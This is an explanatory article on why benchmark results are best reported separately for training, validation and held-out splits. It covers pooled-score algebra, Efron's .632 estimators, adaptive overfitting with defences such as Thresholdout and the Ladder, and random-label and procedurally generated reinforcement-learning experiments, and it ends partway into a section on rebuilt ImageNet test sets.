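# Reporting benchmark results separately for training and held-out splits

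## What training, held-out and pooled scores measure

A benchmark is a set of examples with known correct answers, plus a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare machine-learning systems. To build most such systems, a program fits a model to a set of examples by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the correct answers. The model may then do well on those examples for reasons that do not carry over to others. Researchers therefore divide their examples into splits and keep at least one out of the fitting. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this practice as a simple trick in which model builders may do what they like with the training set and the results are ranked on the test set.

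### The splits and their scores

A hypothetical researcher has 1,000 correctly labeled sentences from restaurant reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative. She wants a classifier, a program that takes a sentence and returns one of the two labels. She shuffles the sentences and puts 800 into a training split, 100 into a validation split and 100 into a held-out split.

The training split contains the examples used to fit the model. After fitting, the classifier labels 784 of the 800 training sentences correctly, a training score of 98%. She can use that score to check whether the method fitted at all, since 55% would have suggested a bug or a method too simple for the task, but not to tell how the classifier will do on next week's reviews. Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that noise in the training data influences both the fitting and the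 training score. If a handful of negative training sentences happen to mention Tuesday, a flexible classifier can raise its training score by treating "Tuesday" as a bad sign, but that rule won't help on new sentences. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, describes estimating a classifier's error on the same samples used to build it as a major mistake that practitioners still make.

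The validation split, often called the development split, contains examples used to choose a model's settings or version, not to fit it. The researcher fits ten versions of her classifier on the 800 training sentences, runs each on the 100 validation sentences and keeps the version with the highest score, 90%. Lecture notes from UMass Amherst distinguish this step, model selection, from model assessment, which is estimating the chosen model's error on new data.

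One might think that the 90% could do both jobs, since no validation sentence took part in the fitting. It can't, because the winner of a comparison is partly the luckiest entrant. Slides from Georgia Tech work through the smallest case, with two candidates: 75% of the time, the lower of the two error estimates is too low. With ten candidates the effect grows. If each of the ten versions would label 85% of new sentences correctly, and if their errors were independent, the best of the ten scores on 100 sentences would average about 90%. (Versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same sentences, which shrinks the effect without removing it.)

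The held-out split contains examples that the researcher has not used to fit the classifier or to choose between versions of it. She runs the chosen version on this split once, at the end, and it labels 86 of the 100 sentences correctly. Of her three scores, this one estimates how well the classifier will work on new examples. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of notes from the University of Edinburgh, defines generalisation error as the expected loss (the average penalty for wrong answers) on a random future example, and treats the held-out split as a sample from which to estimate it.

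That estimate is reliable only if nobody uses the held-out split to make decisions. The University of Cambridge course page *Dataset splitting* gives the example of someone with 900 training items and 100 test items whose method scores 64%, four test items behind an existing method's 68%, and who then thinks of a setting to change. If this person keeps changing settings until their score exceeds 68%, the test items have become a validation split and no held-out split remains. This is adaptive overfitting, in which a held-out score becomes too high because people repeatedly use it to choose methods. The page recommends strictly limiting the number of runs on the test data, ideally to one.

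Some of these decisions are easy to miss. Before splitting the data, the researcher might use all 1,000 sentences to choose the 500 words most closely associated with the labels, then restrict her classifier to those words. The held-out sentences would then have helped to shape the classifier. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial on such errors, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) require every data-dependent operation to exclude the observations later used to estimate performance. They also note that scores can be optimistic without misconduct or a defective classifier.

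The 86% is the score of a classifier trained on only 800 of the 1,000 sentences. A final version trained on all 1,000 would probably do a little better, but she would have no unseen sentences left to test it on. *Supervised Classification* explains that a larger test set gives a more trustworthy estimate but leaves a training set less like the full data on which the final classifier will learn.

A benchmark's operator must also decide whether to let anyone download the held-out examples or to keep them private and run entrants' systems on them itself. *LibriBrain* (2025), a dataset of magnetic brain recordings for decoding speech, designates the recordings for one chapter, about 23 minutes, as its standard test data and holds back two further chapters, about 41 minutes, for future competitions. Keeping a test set private stops entrants from fitting their systems on its examples, but they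 can still use the scores they receive to choose between versions of a system.

### The gap and the pooled score

The generalisation gap is the training score minus the held-out score. In the example, it is 98 minus 86, or 12 percentage points. Statisticians have long studied the same difference in terms of error, and Lei traces their name for it, "optimism", to Bradley Efron in 1986. A wide gap usually means that the model has overfitted, or learned patterns that occur only by chance in the training split. It can also come from distribution shift, a difference in kind or difficulty between the examples in the two splits. If the 100 held-out sentences had happened to be more sarcastic than the training sentences, the gap would have widened without any overfitting. A narrow gap does not by itself show that a model performs well, since a classifier that scores 60% on both splits has a gap of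 zero.

The pooled score is computed over the training and held-out examples together. The classifier labeled 784 of the 800 training sentences and 86 of the 100 held-out sentences correctly, so its pooled score is 870 out of 900, or 96.7%. This is close to the training score because most of the pooled sentences are training sentences. The pooled score is a poor measure of how well the classifier fit its training data, because it includes 100 sentences that weren't used in fitting. It is an even worse estimate of accuracy on new sentences, because the other 800 were used in fitting. It measures the share of these 900 review sentences that the classifier labels correctly, but the researcher doesn't need the classifier to sort them because their correct labels are already known.

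### Where the practice came from

Psychologists met this problem before machine learning existed. Selmer Larson wrote in 1931 that a multiple correlation, which measures how well a weighted sum of predictors tracks an outcome, is likely to be "deceptively large" on the data that supplied the weights, and that people ordinarily use such equations on other data. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Larson worked out a correction formula, and *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) credits him with the hold-out method itself. In 1951 Charles Mosier insisted on judging the weights on a separate, independent sample. To avoid wasting half the data, he used each half in turn for fitting and for checking. Edward Cureton wrote in the same year that least squares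 "over-fits", because it fits the errors in a sample along with the systematic trends. The general form of cross-validation followed in the 1970s. In the version Seymour Geisser introduced in 1975, the analyst divides the data into equal parts, fits on all parts but one, scores on the part left out, repeats this until every part has been left out once, and averages the scores. With ten parts, the restaurant researcher would have ten classifiers, each fitted on 900 sentences and scored on the other 100. The meaning of "validation" has changed over time. Cureton's "validation sample" is the data used for fitting, Arlot and Celisse's is the data kept back for scoring, and most machine-learning researchers now mean the data used to choose between versions.

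### Three senses of "training"

The word "training" is less clear for a large language model than it was when one researcher fitted one model on one file. The model has training data, the text its developer used to set its parameters, usually long before anyone else ran a benchmark on it. The benchmark has a training split, a file of examples on which users may fit something. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its outputs, also fit explanations to examples while the model's parameters stay fixed.

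One such explanation is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as sentiment from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Another is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that the researcher claims carries out a task. To find a circuit, the researcher runs example inputs through the model and searches for the components that matter. This search can fit accidental features of those inputs, much as a classifier can. Mueller and colleagues compare methods of this kind in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), which has a private test set. For a competition on that benchmark, entrants uploaded circuits or featurizers, which are functions that turn activations into quantities a person can interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from featurizing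 methods that used non-linear functions or small neural networks "during training". Training here means fitting the entrants' methods, which did not change the language model under study.

An example can therefore be held out in one sense but still exposed, meaning that it resembles, to some degree, something in the data used to train or tune the system. Suppose the restaurant researcher publishes her 1,000 sentences and a colleague fits a sentiment probe to a language model.

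| The sentence | In the model's own training data? | In the benchmark's training split? | Among the probe's fitting examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held-out review that had been on a public website for years | Quite possibly | No | No |
| A training-split review that postdates the model; the colleague fits the probe on it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A training-split review on which the colleague first trained the model further, and which he then kept aside to test the probe | Yes | Yes | No |
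| A review that a diner writes tomorrow | No | No | No |

The old review from a public website is a case of contamination, the presence of test examples or near copies of them in a model's training data. The problem is easier to overlook with the review that the colleague kept aside for the probe. He is right to report a held-out score for the probe, which was not trained on that review. But the further training has already pushed the model towards the correct label for that sentence, so the probe may well detect sentiment more easily there than in a sentence that neither the probe nor the model was trained on.

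It can also be a mistake to assume that a model has seen the training split. If someone asks a language model to label the 800 training sentences without fitting anything on them, those sentences and the held-out ones may all be new to the model, or it may have seen both sets before.

### How new a held-out example is

Held-out examples can also be more or less new. Suppose that instead of taking the 1,000 sentences from real reviews, the researcher wrote 20 templates, ten positive and ten negative, such as "The staff at [name] could not have been kinder", and filled each one with the same 50 restaurant names. She shuffles and splits the sentences as before. No held-out sentence appears word for word in the training split, but every template and name almost certainly does. A classifier that had only memorised the label for each template would score 100% on the held-out split.

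She could instead set aside five of the names, with all 100 sentences that contain them. The memorising classifier would still score 100%, since it ignores names. This split would be more informative with real reviews, because some restaurants collect mostly bad reviews and a classifier can learn the restaurant instead of the language. If she sets aside two whole templates, one positive and one negative, she again has 100 held-out sentences, but the classifier has nothing to look up, so it can only guess and should score around 50%. A new task, such as picking out the reviews that complain about price, is even further from the training data and tests whether anything the model learned about sentiment is useful there.

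Baygin and colleagues give the clearest account of this choice, using a medical example, EEG, in which analysts cut recordings of the brain's electrical activity into short epochs. An epoch from a known subject is not equivalent to one from a new subject, so 600 epochs from 30 people count as only 30 independent units for any claim about new people. Likewise, the templated sentences count as 20 units for a claim about new templates, and a held-out split of two templates is a sample of two. If we reshuffled the sentences and repeated the test many times, the scores would agree with one another but still would not measure performance on new templates.

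*LibriBrain* scheduled a special scan to record all its held-out data on a separate day from any training data, because test data from the same session can leak information that would not be available in real use. The recordings are still within-subject, so a good held-out score supports the claim that a model works on new days but does not show whether it works on new people.

Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new to the model in use before choosing the split. The hardest split is not always the right one. If a restaurant chain will only give the classifier comments from a form with those same 20 templates, the plain shuffle matches how the model will be used, and the memorising classifier's 100% is a fair forecast of how it will perform.

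## What statistics says about combining the splits

If the sizes of the splits are public, a reader who sees only a pooled score can infer something about the held-out score. How much they can infer depends mainly on what fraction of the pool is training examples.

### The algebra of a pooled score

Write t for the training score, h for the held-out score and w for the training share, the fraction of the pooled examples that come from the training split. The pooled score P is then

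P = w·t + (1 − w)·h

Suppose a benchmark has 800 training examples and 200 held-out examples, so that w is 0.8, and two teams fit methods to it.

| | Training score (800 examples) | Held-out score (200 examples) | Pooled score (1,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Method B | 85% | 80% | 84% |

A has the higher pooled score because its ten-point lead in training adds eight points to the pooled difference, while B's 30-point lead on the held-out split offsets only six. But B gets 60 more of the 200 held-out examples right, and A does no better than chance on them if the task has two equally common labels. The pooled ranking also depends on the sizes of the splits. If the same four scores came from 700 training and 300 held-out examples, B would lead by 83.5% to 81.5%.

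Subtracting h from both sides of the formula gives P − h = w·(t − h), so the pooled score exceeds the held-out score by the training share times the generalisation gap. This difference is larger for methods that generalise worse, and is 36 points for A and 4 points for B.

Now suppose that a paper gives P and w but not t. The training score can't exceed 100%, so P can't exceed w + (1 − w)·h, and rearranging gives a floor for the held-out score:

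h ≥ (P − w)/(1 − w)

With 800 training examples and 200 held-out examples, a pooled score of 86% is compatible with any held-out score from 30% to 100%. The method answered 860 examples correctly. At most 800 of those were training examples, so at least 60 of the 200 held-out answers, or 30%, were correct. The method could also have answered all 200 held-out examples correctly, along with 660 of the training examples.

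The floor is sometimes informative. The restaurant classifier's pooled score of 96.7%, with 800 of 900 examples from training, implies a held-out score of at least 70%. But when P is no higher than w, the floor is zero. A lookup table that stores the training answers and gets everything else wrong has a pooled score of exactly w. If 95% of a benchmark's pool is training data, a method can therefore score 95% without answering any unseen example correctly.

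If the paper reports the training score t as well as the pooled score P, a reader can in principle solve for the held-out score h exactly, but rounding makes the result imprecise. When the training split makes up 80% of the items (w = 0.8), half a point of rounding in P shifts h by 2.5 points, and half a point in t shifts it by another 2.

Weighting the splits differently can change the ranking. With a plain average of the two scores, B leads 82.5% to 72.5%, and its lead is larger with a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower score. With either average, a method can still raise its combined score by doing better on the training examples.

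### Why training scores are too high on average

Statisticians can calculate how large the gap should be in some simple cases, and the standard example is least squares. This method predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input variables, using the weights that minimise the average squared error on n training examples. If the outcomes are such a sum plus random noise with variance σ², predictions made with the true weights would have an average squared error of σ² on any data.

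*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives that the fitted weights have an expected error of σ²(1 − d/n) on the training examples, which is less than the noise variance σ². Adjusting d weights to n examples lets the fit absorb a fraction d/n of the noise. If the analyst collects new outcomes at the same inputs, the noise is different, so the noise that the fit absorbed adds to the error and the expected error becomes σ²(1 + d/n). The difference, 2dσ²/n, is the expected optimism. With 100 examples, 20 variables and a noise variance of 1, the training error averages 0.8 and the error on new outcomes averages 1.2.

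*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) shows that, for any fitting method, the expected optimism is 2/n times the sum, over the training examples, of the covariance between each outcome and the method's prediction for it. If an outcome is too high by chance and the fitted prediction rises with it, the training error shrinks because of a chance error that will not recur in new data. A method that reproduces every training outcome has zero training error and an optimism of 2σ², the same as least squares when d equals n.

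New examples usually have new inputs as well as new outcomes. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares, new inputs can only raise the expected error, so the gap is at least 2dσ²/n. In the example above, normally distributed inputs would raise the expected error from 1.2 to about 1.25. The result does not always hold for other methods. In ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, heavy shrinkage can make predictions less variable at new inputs than at the old ones.

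Training error tends to understate the error on new data, and one alternative to a held-out split is to estimate this gap and add it back. Mallows's Cp, from 1973, does this for least squares, but the gap can be hard to estimate when the fitting method also chooses the variables. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares two such methods. Best subset selection searches over combinations of variables, and the lasso penalises large weights. When both use the same number of variables on average, the training error from best subset selection is generally far more optimistic. An analyst who counts only the variables in the final model will therefore add too little, because that count leaves out the effect of the search.

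### Efron's .632 estimator

The best argument for mixing training and held-out results comes from Bradley Efron, who in 1983 proposed a weighted average of the two for small datasets. If an analyst has only 20 labeled examples, setting some aside leaves too few for either fitting or scoring. Cross-validation uses every example for both, but its estimates vary a lot from one dataset to the next.

Efron used the bootstrap instead of cross-validation. The analyst draws n examples at random from the n available, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.632 for all but very small n. The analyst then fits the method to this sample, scores it on the examples that were not drawn, and repeats this perhaps 50 times. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements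 on Cross-Validation*, found that the resulting left-out error varied less than the cross-validation estimate. Across their 24 simulation experiments, the median ratio of its standard deviation to that of cross-validation was 0.79, which they equate with having 60% more training data.

The left-out error is too high on average, though, because each fit sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. The training error is too low. Efron's estimator combines them:

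estimated error = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × left-out error

The weights come from a rough argument about distance. A training example is at distance zero from the training set. A new example is some distance from the training set, and a left-out example is about 1/0.632 times as far from its bootstrap sample, because that sample has fewer distinct points. If error rises linearly with distance, the true error is 63.2% of the way from the training error to the left-out error.

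For some methods the line is far from straight. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the label of the closest training example. Its training error is zero whatever the data, since every training example is its own closest neighbour. Suppose the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs. The true error is 50% and the left-out error is also 50% on average, but the .632 estimate is 0.632 × 50%, or 31.6%. Efron and Tibshirani credit this example to Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone (1984). They also point out that Efron's original simulations, in which .632 beat all its competitors, did not include methods that overfit this badly.

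Their repair, the .632+ estimator, puts more weight on the left-out error when there is more overfitting. It needs a yardstick for how bad the error could get, and for this it uses the no-information error γ, the error rate if inputs and labels were unrelated. The analyst estimates γ by comparing every prediction with every label in the dataset, matched or not. She then computes a relative overfitting rate R and from it a new weight for the left-out error:

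R = (left-out error − training error)/(γ − training error)

weight = 0.632/(1 − 0.368·R)

With no overfitting, R is 0 and the weight is the original 0.632. For nearest neighbours on random labels, R is (50 − 0)/(50 − 0) = 1, so the weight is 1 and the training error is ignored. The estimate is then 50%, which is correct.

On real samples, .632+ only partly corrects the bias. In two simulations with random labels, where the true error is 50%, .632+ gave average errors of 41.3% and 43.9% with 14 and 20 training examples, compared with 31.0% and 32.0% for plain .632. It still falls short of 50% because it caps the left-out error at the estimated γ, which lowers estimates that are too high by chance but doesn't raise those that are too low. Even so, .632+ was typically closer to the truth on a given dataset than leave-one-out cross-validation, whose estimates had almost no bias but varied more.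 Over all 24 experiments, the typical error of .632+ was about 78% as large as that of cross-validation.

Later work gives reasons for caution. *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items* (2016) notes that the right correction for the left-out error depends on the problem and that nobody can know it in advance. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) proves that, for logistic models with many predictors, .632 settles on a fixed mix of the training and left-out results as the data grow. Even with a lot of data, then, the estimate will be right only if the two biases happen to cancel.

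None of this supports an ordinary pooled score. Efron mixes in the training error to offset a known, opposite bias in his left-out scores, which come from models fitted on less data. A benchmark that scores one finished model on held-out examples doesn't have that bias, so there is nothing for the training score to offset. The pooled comparison of A and B also gave the training score a weight of 0.8, more than twice Efron's 0.368, and that weight came from the sizes of two files. With Efron's weights, B would have won easily.

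### The standard error of a held-out score and of a gap

A pooled score does have one apparent advantage, which is that it rests on more examples. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary if someone drew a new set of examples of the same kind. For a held-out accuracy h on m independent examples it is

√(h(1 − h)/m)

B's score of 80% on 200 examples has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so B's accuracy on new examples is probably between 74% and 86%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. The pooled scores have standard errors of only about one point, but A's pooled score, though precise, is 36 points above its held-out score, which is the one that matters.

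In this formula, m must be the number of independent examples. That number is 20 for the thousand templated sentences, so an analyst who enters 1,000 will get a standard error that is far too small.

The gap combines two scores, so its standard error includes a term for each:

√(t(1 − t)/n + h(1 − h)/m)

where n is the number of training examples. A's gap is 45 points with a standard error of 3.6, and B's is 5 points with a standard error of 3.1. B's gap is thus less than two standard errors from zero, and B may not have overfitted at all. The formula is only approximate, since the fit depends on the training examples and their errors are not an independent sample. With 800 training examples and 200 held-out ones this hardly matters, because the held-out term dominates.

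When two methods are tested on the same held-out examples, it is better to compare them example by example. Suppose one method scores 83% and another 80% on the same 200 examples. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 3.9 points and could easily be chance. But if the methods disagree on only eight examples, and the first is right on seven of them, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the lead is a little over two standard errors. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, recommend a paired test of this kind for competitions, where the leading entries tend to fail on the same examples. Such tests are possible only if the benchmark's maintainers publish results for each example or run the comparison themselves.

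### Choosing the best of many

These standard errors apply to a method that someone picked before looking at its score. The restaurant researcher kept the best of ten versions, so she could expect luck to have raised its score somewhat. This problem is larger on benchmarks that attract many entries.

Suppose k methods all have the same true accuracy, and an operator scores them on n held-out examples and announces the winner. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by at most

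√(ln k/(2n))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The bound follows from a result of Hoeffding's on averages of bounded quantities. For any positive number λ, the average of exp(λ × excess), where the excess is a method's score minus its true accuracy, is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The largest of k such exponentials can't exceed their sum, so the expected largest excess is at most (ln k)/λ + λ/(8n). Choosing λ to make this as small as possible gives the formula. The methods don't have to be independent of one another.

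For 1,000 methods and 200 examples, the bound is 13 points. The actual gain depends on how accurate the methods are and how much they differ. The best of 1,000 independent coin-flippers would score about 61%, a gain of 11 points, and the best of 1,000 unrelated methods with a true accuracy of 80% would gain about 9. Variants of a single method would gain less. Blum and Hardt use the same result of Hoeffding's to show that, with 95% probability, all 1,000 scores are within about 16 points of the truth.

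The number of examples affects the bound on the average gain much more than the number of methods does. With 200 examples and a thousand methods, the bound is 13 points. Increasing the methods to a million raises it only to 19, while increasing the examples to 20,000 instead lowers it to 1.3.

### When each choice depends on the last score

That calculation assumes that all 1,000 methods existed before anyone scored them. In practice, people look at a score, change the method and try again, so the logarithmic bound no longer applies.

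Blum and Hardt use a "boosting attack" to show how much repeated submissions can inflate a score. An entrant who knows nothing about the task submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score 50% or better, and combines them by majority vote into a final list. The surviving lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. With n test examples, the inflation grows with √(k/n), compared with √(ln k/n) for choosing the best single list. On 200 examples, the best of 1,000 random lists would score about 61% and the majority vote nearly 90%, though both would score about 50% on fresh examples.

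Honest analysts can do something similar by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input variables that are pure noise. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the label in the training split and keeps only those whose correlation has the same sign and a reasonable size in the held-out split. She then builds a classifier from the 500 strongest. No classifier can beat 50% on this data, but hers scored over 63% on both splits. The generalisation gap was close to zero, so a report showing both scores would have looked reassuring, and the problem showed up only on fresh data.

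Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, in which a program stands between the analyst and the held-out examples. The version they call Thresholdout works as follows:

1. The analyst submits something to check, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The program computes it on both splits and compares the difference with a threshold, for example 0.04, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
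3. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training score.
4. If it is above, the program returns the held-out score plus some noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Thresholdout also combines the splits, but it gives the analyst a training score only when the held-out examples roughly confirm it. Its guarantee relies on differential privacy, which means that changing any single held-out example hardly changes the output. The analyst therefore can't fit her next classifier to the quirks of those examples. In the noise simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables had a real relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

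In theory, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out split, as long as the number of overfitted questions stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this condition as a limitation. The constants are a bigger obstacle in practice. For the theorem to guarantee with 95% probability that 1,000 answers are all within five points of the truth, allowing for ten overfitted questions, the held-out split must contain about 70 million examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. The simulation is encouraging, but it covers one kind of analyst and one kind of data.

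Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is designed for leaderboards and aims to give an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every one. When a team submits a new entry, the program compares its held-out score with the team's previous best. It publishes the new score, rounded, if it is better by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The random lists in a boosting attack mostly fail to beat the previous best, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, which limits what anyone can learn over a competition. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of ln(kn)/n, and Blum and Hardt prove that no scheme can do better than the square root of (ln k)/n.

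The Ladder also has a version that doesn't require the organiser to choose the margin. It requires an improvement of one standard error, computed from the paired differences described above. Under a simulated boosting attack with 4,000 held-out labels, this version showed only a small bias, while the usual practice of publishing every score produced a large one. In a replay of 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, the rankings hardly changed. That contest had seen little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm there, and the evidence that it helps comes from the simulation.

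The Ladder is weaker if a team can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of held-out examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require ten times as many examples. Both remedies assume that entrants learn about the held-out examples only through the scores, so neither will help if the examples are in a model's training data.

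Blum and Hardt offer one reason repeated use of a test set sometimes does less damage than the worst case suggests. An analyst who checks only whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand.

### Four possible causes of a gap

When a method scores higher on the training split than on the held-out split, there are four things to consider.

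Chance is the easiest explanation to check, because the standard error of the gap measures it. Chance could explain B's 5-point gap but not A's 45-point gap, which is more than 12 standard errors. Another check is to re-split the data at random. In the Kaggle contest, entries did slightly worse on the public test examples than on the private ones. When Blum and Hardt repeatedly split the private examples in half at random, the halves differed by about as much.

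One test for distribution shift is to score a system that was not fitted to either split. If it also scores 10 points lower on the held-out examples, those examples are probably harder, and 10 points of another method's gap may have nothing to do with fitting. This test works only if the system has seen neither split, which is difficult to establish for a large language model.

When people see a gap between the splits, they usually think of memorisation, either of chance patterns in the training examples or of the answers themselves. More training data of the same kind should shrink such a gap, as the n in 2dσ²/n suggests. In a least-squares model, removing variables should shrink it too.

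Choosing a method by its score inflates that score. Selecting on the training score therefore widens the gap between training and held-out scores, while selecting on the held-out score narrows it. In the simulation by Dwork and colleagues, selecting on the held-out score nearly eliminated the gap, even though the classifier had no predictive value. The remedy is to test on examples that played no part in any choice.

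More than one of these causes can contribute to the same gap, and they can cancel out. If the held-out split happens to be easier than the training split, the two scores can be similar even when the model has memorised much of the training split.

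## Controlled experiments that vary what is new in the test

A gap between training and held-out scores can come from chance, distribution shift, memorisation or selection, and researchers can rarely tell which from the scores alone. They can separate these causes by creating the unseen examples themselves, because they then know what is new about each one.

### Random labels

Training a model on random labels can show how much of a training score could be memorisation, because the model has nothing else to learn. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones and trained standard neural networks on it with unchanged settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so the pooled scores below can be calculated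 from the other two columns.

| Network | Training labels | Training score | Test score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, an image-recognition network | True | 100% | 85.8% | 97.6% |
| A plain fully connected network | True | 100% | 52.4% | 92.1% |
| Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% | 85.0% |

Someone who saw only the training scores could not tell these three networks apart, although the last one does no better than chance on new photographs. Its pooled score of 85% still looks respectable. The random labels have no relation to new images, so the network's entire 90-point gap comes from memorisation.

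The team also randomised the labels in ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a network still reached 95.2% training accuracy. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks apparently learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the random labels.

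*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical theory of learning has trouble accounting for this result. A network that could express only simple rules would have a small gap, but it would also fit random labels badly. These networks fitted them almost perfectly, so their small gaps on real labels need another explanation. Researchers therefore cannot infer a small gap from a network's design and have to measure the gap directly.

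### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment such as a video game and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers had long scored most agents in the same environments used for training, and that the most common benchmarks still encouraged this. Scores from such benchmarks are training scores, even if they aren't labelled that way.

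The team built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a number called a seed. The agent starts at the far left and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels in which it reaches the coin. The team trained agents for the same number of steps on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. They then ran each agent, with no further learning, for 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on new levels. They repeated the experiment five times each for a small network and a deeper one.

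| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

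Extra levels raise the small network's test score from 66.8% to 90.0% but lower its training score from 99.5% to 90.9%, so a reader who saw only the training scores would conclude that extra levels make the network worse. With 500 levels, the two networks are almost 10 points apart on new levels but only 1.3 points apart in training, so the same reader would think they were about equally good.

A pooled plot would be misleading in a different way, because it would make adding training levels appear to have no effect. From 500 to 4,000 levels, the small network's test score rises by 8 points and its training score falls by almost as much. The average of the two scores therefore stays nearly flat, at 84.2%, 84.1%, 84.1% and 84.3% for 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 levels.

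The training and test levels come from the same generator, so distribution shift can't explain the gap, and chance is unlikely to explain it over 10,000 episodes. The remaining explanation is that the agents learned particular levels. Even the agent with an unlimited supply of levels saw only about two million of the four billion possible ones during training, and none of the test levels.

Training scores were even less informative in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version with several coins per level. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, while agents trained on 102,400 levels averaged 13.8 on both. Between those two training set sizes, the training score dipped to 10.4 and then recovered. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the recovery to an implicit curriculum, in which an agent with enough levels is more likely to learn skills in some that help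 in others. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes.

The choice of score can also affect which methods a field adopts. Penalties on large weights, random masking of the image and other standard methods for reducing overfitting all improved the test scores of CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels. Reinforcement-learning researchers had seldom used these methods, presumably because the benefit doesn't show when an agent is trained and tested in the same environments.

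*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the design of CoinRun, a single simple game, to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. It plotted training and test returns (total reward per episode) separately for each game. The training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test returns. In a few games, the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both training and test levels.

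They also ran an experiment that roughly imitates the older benchmarks based on Atari games. Every episode started at the first level of a fixed sequence, and the agent moved to the next level each time it completed one. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave what the paper calls "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the team put the levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

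Procgen has two recommended protocols, so a score is ambiguous unless the paper names the one it used. Researchers train and test on the full range of levels to measure how fast agents learn. To measure generalisation, they train on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy setting, and test on the full range. The second protocol became common practice. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, trains on the first 200 levels of each game and records both training and test performance.

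### Rebuilt test sets

Unlike a game generator, which can produce new levels indefinitely, a photograph benchmark is a fixed collection, so getting new test images requires repeating the original collection process. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning models against the same test images. For ImageNet, they rebuilt the validation set because most papers had both developed and tested their models on it. They used the same image sources and labeling instructions as the original.

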